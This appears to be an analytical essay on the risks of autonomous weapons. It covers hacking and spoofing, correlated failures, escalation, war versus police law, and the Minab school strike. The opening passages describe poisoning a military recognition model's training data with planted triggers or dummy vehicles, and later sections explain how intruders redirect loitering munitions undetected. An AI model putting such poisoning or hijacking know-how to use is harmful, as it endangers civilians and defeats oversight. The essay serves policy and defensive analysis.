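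The printed patches tested from the air had to exploit weaknesses the model already had, which usually required a precise pattern. An attacker who plants a weakness in the model can choose what triggers it, such as a large, simple shape that stays visible in haze or from high altitude. Such a trigger could therefore work outdoors where a printed patch fails. However, the attacker must first get his images into the training set, and the developers may later retrain the model on clean data, which could remove the weakness.

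An enemy may be able to do this without breaking in. When developers collect new images from the battlefield, the enemy can arrange what they photograph. If he parks dummy vehicles where drones will film them, and the people who label the images mistake them for real ones, false examples enter the training set. This would be spoofing, although it affects the next version of the model instead of the drone that filmed the dummies. The labelers are the main safeguard, and they have to work quickly if the model is to keep up with the war.

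### US weapon security since 2018

When GAO reported its findings in 2018, the Department of Defense had only begun to take the cybersecurity of its weapons seriously. It had had cybersecurity rules for decades but had applied them to weapons for only a few years. Axios' *Report finds cyber vulnerabilities in U.S. military weapons systems* (2018) quotes GAO's conclusion that the department therefore probably had "an entire generation" of systems whose designers had not adequately considered cybersecurity. From 2014 the department issued or revised at least 15 policies and guides. In some of them it asked developers to assume that attackers would sometimes get in, and to design weapons that could keep operating in a limited way.

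DOT&E's latest annual report, from March 2026, gives some reason to think security has improved. Of the 12 systems it assessed, the office judged 6 survivable, 4 not survivable and 2 partly survivable. Over the previous nine years, it had judged only 40 of 132 systems, or 30 per cent, survivable. But the latest sample is small, and if the true rate were still 30 per cent, at least 6 of 12 systems would pass by chance about 12 per cent of the time. Survivability also covers physical attack, though DOT&E attributes the failures mainly to cyber vulnerabilities.

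The office also runs a programme in which teams act as enemy hackers during military exercises. It supported more than 70 assessments in the 2025 fiscal year. DOT&E reports that these teams are finding it harder to gain and keep access, but also that they need more resources. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the teams' limited resources, which would not hold back a well-funded enemy, rather than from better defences.

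Other findings resemble those of 2018. DOT&E still reports that its tests are limited because testers are not allowed to attack some networks and subsystems. It also found gaps in how units report and respond to detected intrusions. Connections between systems are a growing concern because a weakness in one system can put others at risk, and shared cloud services concentrate the risks of several missions.

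The office now has fewer people to look for such problems, because the defense secretary ordered it to cut its civilian staff in May 2025. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that its authorised civilian positions fell from 89 to 30 within a month, then partly recovered to 45 by January 2026. The cyber assessment programme shrank less than the office as a whole, from 10 positions to 5 and then back to 9. The number of weapon programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 to 173, though this somewhat overstates the loss of scrutiny, since DOT&E says it merged some entries on the list.

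GAO nevertheless found that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes GAO as saying that the cuts "constrain the depth and breadth of oversight". Fewer reported vulnerabilities in the coming years could therefore mean either that weapons have become more secure or that fewer people have checked them.

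### Autonomy and what an intruder needs

Any weapon with software can have these weaknesses, even one with a pilot on board. In Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* (2015), Scharre compared three kinds of aircraft to argue that autonomy makes the consequences of a hack worse because it changes what an intruder has to do after getting in.

Hackers might be able to ground a modern fighter, but they would struggle to take control of it with a pilot in the cockpit. A remotely piloted drone has no pilot on board to resist them, but they would need to reproduce its controls to fly it. With an autonomous weapon, they need only change its high-level guidance, because the weapon carries out the rest itself.

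A loitering munition follows the guidance its operator set before launch. An intruder who moved its search area by changing a few coordinates would not have to fly the drone, watch its video, recognise a target or stay connected. The shorter connection would give the owner less time to catch him. The University of Texas team found it difficult to steer a spoofed helicopter precisely, but this intruder would avoid that difficulty because the weapon's own software would navigate to the new area and recognise targets there.

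EFF also argues that if no human is near the weapon, people may take longer to realise that an enemy has compromised it, and nobody can reach a physical off-switch. GAO's tests support the point about slow detection, because even operators at the affected terminals often noticed nothing. A software "kill switch" may not help, since it works only if the link is intact and the system still responds to commands.

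The argument concerns what happens after an intruder gets in, and gives no reason to think that autonomous weapons are easier to break into. A weapon that flies without a link is harder to break into during its mission, so the intruder would have to change its guidance before launch, when the owner can still compare it with the original order. Moving the search area of a drone that has learned to recognise only propane tanks will not make it hunt its owner's lorries. But if both sides use similar vehicles, moving a drone's search area over its owner's troops could be enough to make it attack their vehicles.

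Scharre reasoned from how the systems work that an adversary "could theoretically" take control of an unmanned vehicle, but he gave no example of an armed one being turned against its owner's side. GAO's testers took control of weapon systems, but they worked for the owner and mostly attacked systems still under development. A commander cannot use either source to estimate how likely an enemy is to hijack an autonomous weapon in combat.

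A lack of confirmed cases would be only weak evidence that the danger is small. Outside air defence, few armies use weapons that select their own targets, so there have been few opportunities to hack them. An army that lost control of a weapon would have good reason to keep the incident secret, and an intruder might save his access for a more important moment. The owner might also mistake the hack for a malfunction, as the operators in GAO's example did when their system rebooted.

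Enemies can also jam or spoof a weapon, which is easier than hacking it because neither requires months of work on that weapon's software. Hacking is worth the effort when the intruder wants something that jamming and spoofing cannot provide, such as secret observation or an attack on a place he chooses.

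## How one fault becomes many wrong attacks

A hacked, deceived or malfunctioning weapon may attack one wrong target or help to attack dozens. The number depends largely on how many weapons have the same fault and how quickly somebody stops them. Scharre uses the term "damage potential" for the harm a failing weapon could do before a human corrects it. He argues that each failure of an autonomous weapon could do more damage, even if autonomous weapons failed less often than weapons under human control.

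### Multiplying the harm

According to Scharre, damage potential depends on a weapon's armament, the kind of target it attacks, the delay before somebody intervenes, the speed of its attacks, its ammunition and its range. Other weapons of the same type probably have the same software flaw, so he advises armed forces to add up the damage potential of all those in use at one time. A simple product captures most of this list:

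harm = *N* × *a* × *w* × *d*

Here *N* is the number of weapons in use that share the fault, *a* is the number of attacks each makes before somebody stops it, *w* is the share of those attacks that are wrong, and *d* is the average number of deaths per wrong attack. The value of *d* depends on the warhead, the place attacked and the rules on when the weapon may kill.

Suppose an army sends out 40 drones with the same fault. Each attacks three times before anyone can stop it, and half the attacks are wrong. That makes 40 × 3 × 0.5 = 60 wrong attacks, which kill 120 people if each kills two. A single drone whose operator stops it after its first error makes one wrong attack and kills two people. The table shows some variations, also with invented numbers.

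| Situation | Calculation | Wrong attacks |
|---|---|---|
| One drone, stopped after its first error | 1 | 1 |
| 40 loitering munitions, one attack each | 40 × 1 × 0.5 | 20 |
| 40 drones with three missiles, each stopped after its own first error | 40 × 0.875 | 35 |
| 40 drones, three attacks each | 40 × 3 × 0.5 | 60 |
| The same 40 drones, with 84% of attacks wrong | 40 × 3 × 0.84 | 101 |

Comparing 60 wrong attacks with one exaggerates the value of an operator, because it also compares 40 drones with one. If 40 operators each stopped their own drone after its first error, there would still be about 35 wrong attacks, since seven out of eight drones would make at least one error in three attempts. Most of the benefit comes from one operator's warning stopping the other 39 drones.

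In 2003, after a Patriot battery shot down the British Tornado, the US Army kept its Patriots on standby to prevent automatic firing. Another battery still killed an American pilot later in the campaign, but Scharre argues that the crews' ability to halt their weapons kept individual mistakes from turning into mass killing of their own side. A Patriot that nobody could stop might have fired again the next time it mislabeled an aircraft whose transponder was silent.

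A weapon with a low error rate can still make many errors if it has many chances to make them. Scharre gives the example of a weapon with a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking its own side. If that chance applies to each encounter with a friendly aircraft or vehicle, an army that has two million such encounters in a campaign should expect 200 attacks on its own forces.

### Why identical weapons fail together

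Two copies of a program give the same output if they receive the same input. If a recognition model mistakes one type of tractor for a missile launcher, every drone with that model can make the same mistake on the same day. Scharre cites a retired US Air Force general's account that all the onboard computer systems on eight F-22 fighters shut down when the aircraft crossed the International Date Line on their first deployment to the Pacific. The developers knew about the date line, but they had not discovered in testing what crossing it would do to the software.

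People's mistakes vary more. One soldier misreads a map, another fires too soon and a third hesitates. A single human error can kill many people, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of soldiers across a battlefield would make the same mistake.

A shared fault can make many weapons far more likely to fail together without changing the average number of failures. Suppose each of 40 weapons has a 1 per cent chance of failing on any day, so an average of 0.4 weapons fail per day. If the failures are independent, at least one weapon fails on about 33 per cent of days, but ten or more fail together on fewer than one day in 100 billion. If the weapons all share a fault that the same conditions trigger, all 40 fail on an average of one day in 100, and none fail on the other days.

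Real weapons would fall between these extremes, because 40 drones rarely see the same thing. One may be in fog while another has a clear view. Errors are most likely to coincide when something affects a whole region or fleet, such as snow, false satellite signals, a new type of enemy vehicle or a bad software update.

Human errors can also coincide, for instance when a headquarters sends every unit the same wrong map. Crews who always accept the computer's labels lose the variety that Scharre values. If 40 operators approve the same wrong label, the result is the same as if there were no operators. Scharre quotes an Army investigation that criticised the Patriot community for "trusting the system without question".

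### How ammunition and range limit the harm

A weapon cannot make more attacks than its ammunition allows. Forty drones with three missiles each can make at most 120 wrong attacks, and 40 loitering munitions can make at most 40. A weapon's range and flying time limit how many wrong targets it can come across.

Scharre shows this with weapons that attack radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew has to fire it at a known or likely radar. The Israeli Harpy, a loitering munition, can search a wide area for more than two and a half hours. Each can destroy only one target. But if both had the same faulty targeting software, the Harpy would have over 30 times as long to find something it should not attack. Operators who noticed the problem could stop launching Harpies but might be unable to recall those already in the air.

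Scharre then imagines a reusable drone that carries several missiles and stays in the air for 8 to 24 hours. If the drone has to radio a picture of each radar to an operator for approval, a faulty missile can still go astray, but the operator can refuse further attacks. Without that approval step, the drone could keep attacking the wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

Armed forces would probably also use a reusable drone differently. Launching a Harpy is a decision to use lethal force, because the weapon cannot come back. An army can send a reusable drone on patrol before any fighting has begun. Scharre warns that if the drone is armed and needs no approval to attack, its owner may have left the decision to start fighting to the software.

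### False alarms and self-defence

A computer's false alarm can be dangerous even if the computer controls no weapons. On 26 September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Soviet doctrine required the duty officer, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, to report the attack to his superiors. Petrov thought an American first strike with only five missiles made no sense and suspected the new computer system, so he reported a malfunction. He was right. The satellites had registered sunlight reflected off clouds as missile launches.

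Scharre writes that an autonomous system in Petrov's place would have done "whatever it was programmed to do." The case shows how a person can use knowledge that a system's designers left out. However, nobody knows whether Petrov's superiors would have ordered a counterattack if he had reported the missiles as real. His reasoning also worked only because the supposed attack was so small. In 1980 a faulty computer chip at NORAD, the command that watches for attacks on North America, produced a false alarm of 2,200 Soviet missiles. The staff had no reason to doubt that number, so they needed time to discover the fault. They found it just before the national security adviser was going to tell President Carter.

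Automated air defences allow much less time. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense*, Leys considers two states that have not yet started fighting. A missile-defence battery near a disputed border might mistake a rival's routine air patrol, or even a flock of geese, for an incoming missile. The geese example is based on an American false alarm in the 1950s.

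The government that owned the battery would probably claim self-defence. Many lawyers accept that a state may strike just before an attack if the need is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no alternative. But Leys finds little legal support for excusing a strike made by honest mistake. The International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, treats the necessity of self-defence as an objective question. So a state whose battery shot down a harmless patrol could not justify the strike by showing that the computer had reported a missile.

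It is less clear whether the other state could lawfully shoot back. The UN Charter permits self-defence against an "armed attack", and Leys suggests that an attack by an autonomous weapon might not count if no commander directly ordered it. He relies on a case in which the court distinguished between sending fighters into another country and supplying weapons to fighters there. This is a weak basis, because a state that deploys its own weapon is doing more than supplying arms to somebody else. Leys also cites a later judgment that left open whether mining a single warship could justify self-defence. Governments would have to decide how to respond long before a court could settle the question.

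### Automated systems that react to each other

If both sides have automated systems, each system may treat the other's response as a new threat. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* summarises warnings that this could lead to "flash wars". The term alludes to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost nearly 10 per cent of its value in minutes.

The first official report on the crash, which Scharre summarises, blamed an automated program that sold in 20 minutes what traders would normally sell over several hours. High-speed trading programs reacted to the sale and drove prices down further. Other researchers disputed this account, and in 2015 US prosecutors charged a London trader with market manipulation. If he deliberately triggered the programs, the crash is also an example of deception. Leys adds a less serious case in which two sellers' pricing programs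 on Amazon reacted to each other until a textbook about flies was priced at $23.7 million.

Whether such a loop grows depends on how strongly each side responds. Suppose each side's weapons answer every 10 shots with 12. A full round of replies then multiplies the number of shots by 1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44, so 10 shots become about 380 after ten rounds. If each side answers 10 shots with 9, only about one shot remains after ten rounds. Rivals do not share their software, so designers know only how their own side's weapons will respond, and nobody can test the two systems together in advance.

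Leys proposes that groups of drones hold fire until they are hit, unless human lives are at risk. That would stop a false alarm from starting the loop, though it would not limit the response to a real hit.

War differs from the stock market in two ways. Scharre points out that market regulators can make exchanges stop trading when prices fall too fast, which happened more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. In war, nobody has the authority to stop both sides. The second difference is that fighting is slower than trading and uses up weapons. Trading programs can exchange thousands of orders in seconds, but drones and missiles take time to reach their targets, and forces lose drones and run out of ammunition as they fight. A clash between two groups of drones would probably end unless somebody sent more. A flash war is therefore more plausible between large forces already within range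 of each other, or in cyberspace, where attacks travel quickly and use no ammunition.

RAND, an American research organisation, explored such reactions in a wargame for its 2020 report *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. Players set their autonomous systems to different levels of autonomy to show resolve, and the speed of these systems led to unintended escalation. This suggests that a government might make a dangerous threat by giving its own commanders less control. RAND also expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals between opponents, especially signals that one side wants to de-escalate.

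RAND calls the report exploratory and recommends more games with other scenarios. Players in a wargame risk no lives, and its organisers have to assume how quickly future weapons will react and what they will do. One game can show that unintended escalation is possible and worth studying, but not how likely it is.

### Deceived weapons and claims of accident

An enemy could also deceive a weapon into attacking someone outside the fight. In one of Leys's hypothetical cases, Hamas puts a targeting radar on the roof of a school in Gaza, and an Israeli Harpy detects the signal and dives into the building. Hamas would need only a transmitter that the weapon is designed to attack. The Harpy would destroy itself along with any data it had not already sent, so Israel might be unable to prove what it had detected. A group that wanted to start a war between two other parties could use the same trick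 by placing the transmitter on the territory of a neutral state.

The government of that state would have to decide whether the strike was deliberate. It would not help much if the weapon's owner said it was an accident, because a government that had attacked deliberately would say the same. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (Leys, 2018) imagines several crises, including one in which a Russian air-defence battery shoots down a Turkish jet carrying prominent politicians. Russia says that the automatic targeting system may have malfunctioned, and no one can check whether it did.

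This uncertainty could lead to retaliation, but Leys thinks it could also help prevent a war. Turkey belongs to NATO and could demand American military action against Russia. If the United States didn't want to fight, it could accept that the attack might have been an accident and call for an inspection of the battery.

### Why an accidental strike need not lead to war

States have often accepted serious incidents without going to war. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes, relying on reports from the ship's Aegis system, mistook an Iranian airliner for a military aircraft and shot it down. This did not lead to a full-scale war. When Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, President Trump suggested that a "loose and stupid" commander had done it by mistake. Blaming one officer made it easier not to retaliate, whether or not Trump was right. More recently, Estonia did not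 respond with force when stray Ukrainian drones repeatedly entered its airspace, and Azerbaijan reached a settlement with Russia over the airliner that crashed near Aktau.

The loss of an uncrewed machine is also easier to accept than the death of a pilot. Leys compares the public outcry in the United States after Iran detained ten American sailors in January 2016 with the muted reaction when China seized an American underwater drone that December. He concludes that autonomous patrols could make clashes over disputed territory more likely but less dangerous. But the clashes would be less dangerous only if the machines attacked each other. If an autonomous drone kills a pilot or a family on the ground, the fact that it had no crew will do little to calm the victims' country.

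These examples are good evidence that a single accident does not make war inevitable, but weaker evidence about what would happen if many identical weapons failed at once. In each example, leaders had time to find out what had happened, and none involved dozens of wrong attacks within an hour. The targets would matter as well as the number of attacks. If 40 drones all attacked tractors, even a hostile government might suspect a software fault, but if they all attacked its radars, it would have good reason to fear an invasion was about to begin.

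A country will also find it much harder to accept an accident if the attacks continue. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warns that if combat becomes too fast for humans to control, leaders may be unable to manage escalation and may find it harder to end a war. Slow weapons can cause the same problem if nobody can contact them. In another of Leys's scenarios, the United States sends autonomous submarines to sink Chinese warships, and both countries then destroy much of each other's communications. Two weeks later they agree to a ceasefire, but the news does not reach one of the submarines, which sinks a Chinese cruiser. American officials have to admit that they cannot call off the others, and China breaks off the peace talks.

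## What the law permits in war and forbids in peace

The number of deaths per wrong attack depends partly on the rules about when a weapon may kill, which differ greatly between peace and war. Police must justify each killing by the danger the person posed, whereas an army at war may kill enemy soldiers because they are enemy soldiers, even while they sleep. This difference is the main basis for the claim that a machine's mistakes matter more in war, though some reasons for the claim have little to do with law.

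### When police may kill

In most of Europe, the rule comes from Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to life. Police and other state agents may use potentially deadly force only if it is "absolutely necessary" to defend someone against unlawful violence, to make an arrest or prevent an escape, or to put down a riot. United Nations principles from 1990 are narrower and permit intentional killing with firearms only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life.

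The leading judgment is *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 1995). In March 1988, British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army (IRA) in Gibraltar. Their superiors had told them that a car bomb was in place, that any of the three could set it off by pressing a button, and that they would probably do so if challenged. The soldiers saw hand movements that looked like an attempt to press the button, and fired until the suspects could no longer press it. The three had been planning a bombing, but they were unarmed and had no detonator, and the car contained no bomb.

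The Court did not blame the soldiers, because they honestly believed, for good reasons, that they had to shoot to save lives. But it held that Britain had broken Article 2 by the way the authorities ran the operation. They could have stopped the suspects at the border, and they made too little allowance for error. One soldier had looked briefly at the outside of the parked car and reported a suspected bomb. The Court took this to mean little more than that he could not rule one out, but the soldiers who fired understood that there definitely was a bomb. Because they were trained to keep firing until a suspect was dead, the authorities should have taken the greatest care over what they told them.

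Nine of the 19 judges dissented. They accepted the standard but thought the authorities had met it, since assuming there was no bomb could have led to many deaths. They also denied that the briefing had made the shootings almost unavoidable. A police siren that happened to sound at that moment may have caused the suspects' sudden movements, and without it the soldiers might have arrested them without firing.

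The case is relevant to machines because the European Court of Human Rights examined how the operation was planned and controlled, as well as the decision to fire. It also confirmed that Article 2 covers unintended deaths. A police force that armed a robot and gave it a poor recognition model could therefore violate Article 2 even if the officer who relied on the robot's label had good reason to believe it.

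### When soldiers may kill

The main rules on attacks in armed conflict are in Articles 48 to 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States has not joined it. But Schmitt and Thurnher, who both taught law at the US Naval War College, note in *Out of the Loop* (2013) that most of these rules reflect customary law, which binds states through their general practice.

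Under the basic rule of distinction, attackers must distinguish combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and may aim only at combatants and military objectives. They do not have to show that a particular enemy soldier is dangerous, or warn him first. The International Committee of the Red Cross has argued that they should not kill an enemy whom they could capture without extra risk, but many military lawyers deny that the law requires this. Attackers may not target soldiers who have surrendered or are too badly wounded to fight, or medics and chaplains. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

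In war, the rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage that the attackers anticipate. The deaths of enemy soldiers do not count against the attack. In police law, proportionality requires force to match the threat that it averts, so the suspect's life counts too.

Attackers must also take precautions. They have to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective, choose weapons and methods that keep civilian harm low, and cancel or suspend the attack if they find the target is civilian. They must warn civilians whom the attack may affect, unless circumstances do not permit.

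If attackers doubt whether a person is a civilian, they must treat the person as one. A similar rule protects homes, schools and other buildings that normally serve civilian purposes. The treaty does not define how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it in 1998, the government declared that the rule on persons applied only to substantial doubt and did not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. No confidence threshold can therefore be derived from the treaty. A system's score of 87 per cent for "tank" is not a probability, so it does not mean that 13 per cent of legal doubt remains.

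| | Policing | Armed conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Whom may the state kill on purpose? | Someone whose death is strictly necessary to protect life | Enemy combatants, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting |
| Must the person pose a threat at that moment? | Yes | Not if the person is a combatant |
| Must there be a warning or an attempt to arrest? | Yes, where possible | Not for combatants |
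| What about bystanders? | The authorities must plan the operation to minimise the risk to life | Attackers may accept expected deaths that are not excessive |
| What if there is doubt? | Police need good reasons to believe that life is in danger | Attackers must presume that the person is a civilian |

Human rights law still applies during a war, but the International Court of Justice held in 1996 that the law of war determines whether a killing in combat is arbitrary and therefore unlawful.

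Autonomous weapons make it harder to take precautions because the people who launch them may not know exactly what the weapons will hit, or where and when. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, written for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) conclude that using these weapons is lawful only if the users can reliably foresee their effects and limit them as the law requires. They found no agreement on how much of this work people must do themselves. An army may leave verification to software that does it well enough if the law regulates only the effects of an attack, but if the law also requires human judgment, a person must make that judgment however good the software is.

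### One wrong label in four machines

Suppose a plumber is walking home at dusk with a pipe on his shoulder, and a recognition model labels him an armed man and a threat. Whether the mistake endangers him depends on what machine the camera is mounted on.

A delivery drone can only respond to the label by keeping its distance, either by flying around him or by taking the parcel back to the depot. He could still die if the drone broke down and fell on him, but the wrong label would not cause that.

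A driverless car treats a person as something to avoid, whether or not he has a gun. If its software wrongly predicts that the plumber is about to step into the road, the car brakes, and another car may hit it from behind. But the plumber is in much more danger if the software fails to detect him.

Police could deliberately kill him with an armed robot, but they would need more than the label to justify it. They would need good reason to believe that he was about to attack somebody and that nothing less than deadly force would stop him. They would normally have to order him to drop the weapon, which would give him a chance to put down the pipe. They could also wait, since nobody would die if he shot the robot. The officers might still trust the label too much, as the soldiers in Gibraltar trusted the report of a bomb.

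Suppose the operators of a loitering munition have set it to attack armed men in an area where they believe only enemy soldiers remain. It may dive at a civilian as soon as its software scores him above the threshold for an armed man. The law would not require the operators to warn an enemy soldier or to show that he threatened anyone. The law protects the civilian, but nobody looks at him before the munition strikes, so his safety depends on what the commander and the developers did beforehand.

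| Machine | What it does with the wrong label | Legal barriers | Practical barriers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery drone | Keeps its distance | No right to use force | It carries no weapon |
| Driverless car | Brakes or steers away | No right to use force | Its software treats any contact with a person as a failure |
| Police robot | Alerts an officer, who may authorise force | Necessity, a threat to life, a warning where possible | The plumber can respond, and the officer can wait |
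| Loitering munition | Attacks | Distinction, precautions and the rule on doubt | Search area, time limit and threshold, all set before launch |

Even if the drone correctly labels a person as armed, the attack may still be unlawful, because a farmer who carries a rifle to protect his sheep is a civilian.

The barriers can greatly reduce the number of deaths even if the model makes the same number of mistakes in every machine. Suppose that when the police robot wrongly labels a man, the officer wrongly concludes in one case out of five that he threatens somebody. The warning fails to clear things up in one out of five of those cases, and in half of the cases where it fails, the officer fires and kills him. The chance that a wrong label leads to a death is then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.02, or 2 in 100. If the munition attacks everyone with that label and kills 80 per cent of them, the chance is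 80 in 100.

These numbers are invented, and the calculation understates the risk of police error because it treats each barrier as independent. An officer who wrongly believes that a man has a gun is also more likely to misread his movements. The soldiers in Gibraltar interpreted every gesture in light of the bomb they had heard about. The gap would therefore be narrower in practice, though the munition would still have no barrier that could work after the drone detected its target.

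### Where the extra danger comes from

A weapon's normal function is to destroy things and kill people, so a fault that gives it the wrong target can kill someone even if everything else works perfectly. A fault in a car has to disrupt the driving itself to kill anyone. The difference comes from what engineers built the machine to do, so an armed police robot poses the same danger as a munition.

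The most important legal difference is that soldiers do not have to show that the person they attack poses a threat. Police would have to be wrong about several things to kill the plumber, including his intentions and the need for force, while soldiers would only have to mistake him for an enemy. His behaviour is also less likely to save him in war. Police have no reason to shoot a suspect who walks away or lies down to sleep, but soldiers may attack an enemy soldier who does either. The plumber could try to surrender, but he would have to know that a drone had selected him, and the drone would have to be able to recognise the gesture.

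The law of war also lets commanders accept some civilian deaths in exchange for a military advantage, and they can misjudge either one. This kind of error hardly exists in policing. Suppose software estimates that bombing a headquarters will kill two civilians, which may be lawful. If 20 civilians are inside, the error has led the commander to approve an attack that he might have had to reject. If the headquarters moved out last week, the count may be right, but the deaths bring no military advantage. Police can also kill bystanders unintentionally without breaking Article 2, but they may not accept those deaths in exchange for an advantage over an enemy.

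Criminals may try to fool a police robot or hack a car, but an enemy army can employ specialists to look for inputs that cause errors, and the law of war permits many forms of deception. An enemy can also cause an error when it will do the most damage. A weapon's average error rate in tests is therefore a poor guide to how it will perform in battle.

Finally, stopping is not always safe. A driverless car can usually pull over and a delivery drone can land, but an air-defence battery that shuts down leaves the people behind it as unprotected as the soldiers at Dhahran. Stopping is less of a problem for a loitering munition that is searching for targets, because it can usually crash in an empty field, and its owner loses a drone and the chance to hit something. But soldiers who need the drone to destroy a gun that is firing at them would remain under fire. Also, nobody can carry out the duty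 to suspend a doubtful attack if the drone has no link to an operator and its software detects nothing wrong.

### Whether an honest mistake is lawful

Lawyers disagree about whether an attack on civilians is unlawful if the attacker made an honest and reasonable mistake.

Those who would excuse a mistaken attack point out that the treaty requires only feasible precautions, and that proportionality depends on the harm attackers expect. On this view, a commander who has taken every feasible precaution has complied with the law, even if his information was wrong. After the Second World War, an American military tribunal applied similar reasoning to Lothar Rendulic, a German general who had devastated northern Norway to slow a Soviet advance that never came. The judges cleared him of that charge because the danger had seemed real to him at the time. A stricter rule would require certainty that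 soldiers seldom have.

The opposing view is that an attack breaks the ban on attacking civilians if the victims are civilians, whatever the attacker believed. A reasonable mistake may be a good reason not to punish a soldier, but it does not give his state the right to kill a civilian. The International Court of Justice is similarly strict about self-defence, where an honest false alarm does not justify a strike. Excusing mistakes generously could also reward armies for using bad equipment. If it is reasonable for soldiers to rely on whatever their computers report, an army with unreliable software will be excused more often than one that paid for better software.

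Police law has a similar dispute. In 2016, the European Court of Human Rights decided *Armani Da Silva v. the United Kingdom*, a case about Jean Charles de Menezes, whom London police shot dead in 2005 after mistaking him for a suicide bomber. The British government argued that judges should assess an officer's reasons from the officer's own point of view. An outside party wanted them to ask whether the officer's belief was objectively reasonable. The Court sided with the government on this point, partly because judges are detached from the events.

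The law can therefore excuse honest mistakes in peace as well as in war. The larger difference is that a police officer who shoots must believe that someone is about to take a life, while a soldier need only believe that someone belongs to the enemy. A single label from a computer can be enough to persuade the soldier of that.

An autonomous weapon has no beliefs, so judges would have to ask what the people who launched it had good reason to expect. That would be close to the approach in McCann, where the soldiers' honest belief did not excuse the planning of the operation. A commander who knew that the model's training data contained no snow could hardly claim that he had no good reason to expect errors in snow.

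### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war between the United States, Israel and Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, but officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation said some Pentagon staff knew within hours that American forces had hit the school.

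People, not an autonomous weapon, chose the target in Minab, and there is no sign that the missiles went off course. Human Rights Watch's *US/Israel* (2026) concluded from the pattern of damage that accurate guided weapons had hit the school and buildings in the compound next to it. A UN fact-finding mission later found that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. The case is relevant because a wrong classification passed through every stage of a modern targeting process.

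The school stood on land that had been part of a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that by 2017 walls separated it from the base and it had its own entrances. By 2018 it had brightly painted walls and a football pitch. One American analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, which still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

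Before the war, staff at US Central Command, which is responsible for the region, entered the site and other potential targets into the Maven Smart System. Maven, made by the American company Palantir, combines more than 150 sources of data for commanders. It cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. The officials told reporters that some staff relied on it too much and expected it to flag outdated information. Palantir said it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. A person familiar with the matter said the company has since added a function that rechecks the intelligence behind a target.

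The Pentagon had also dismantled most of its teams for preventing civilian harm. Central Command's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and no such team reviewed the site. It is unclear whether a review would have caught the mistake.

The Pentagon has kept its report secret, so most of what is known about its findings comes from unnamed officials. Advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*.

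The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. It concluded that the United States had known of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and had acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The same article mentions another problem with the intelligence, which suggested that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The United States rejected the mission's report, which is not legally binding. Common Dreams' *Deep-Dive Investigation Examines Minab School Bombing* quotes the head of Central Command telling Congress that the school was on an active cruise missile base. The mission found no evidence that anyone was using the school itself for military purposes.

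What the attackers knew affects how serious the offence was. Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* argued that if the attackers failed to identify the school, they were grossly negligent and seriously violated the law of war. If they knew it was there and attacked without taking feasible precautions such as striking at night, it argued, prosecutors should investigate the attack as a war crime. Neither possibility makes the attack lawful, so Minab was not a killing that the law of war permitted.

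Civilians are off limits in war as well as in peace, but the comparison still holds because attackers have to show less before they strike in war. Police could not have fired a missile at the building just because a database listed it as a military facility. They would have had to show that somebody inside was about to kill, and the first proper look would have revealed a school. In war, the listing was enough to make the building a target unless somebody questioned it.

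The rule on doubt could have protected the school only if the people who approved the strike had known about the doubt, but the analyst's remarks stayed in a separate system. In Gibraltar, the suspicion of the soldier who inspected the car had become a certainty by the time it reached the soldiers who fired. Software in an autonomous weapon can remove doubt in the same way, by turning a score just above the threshold into an unqualified instruction to attack.

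### Whether machines might make fewer mistakes

Minab also reflects badly on human judgment, as does the American drone strike in Kabul in August 2021, which killed ten civilians because of a misidentification. If people make such mistakes, refusing to use machines could lead to more deaths.

Schmitt and Thurnher made this argument in response to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. They thought existing law would already prohibit some of these weapons and severely restrict the use of others. In their view, a complete ban would rest on speculation about future technology and could rule out weapons that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. They also expected armies to want such weapons for their speed and resistance to jamming.

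There are good reasons to think machines could sometimes do better than people. Software does not get tired or want revenge, and an uncrewed drone does not have to shoot first to protect itself. The Patriot crew who shot down the British Tornado in 2003 thought a missile was heading for them. In that situation, a commander can order a drone to wait and accept the risk of losing it.

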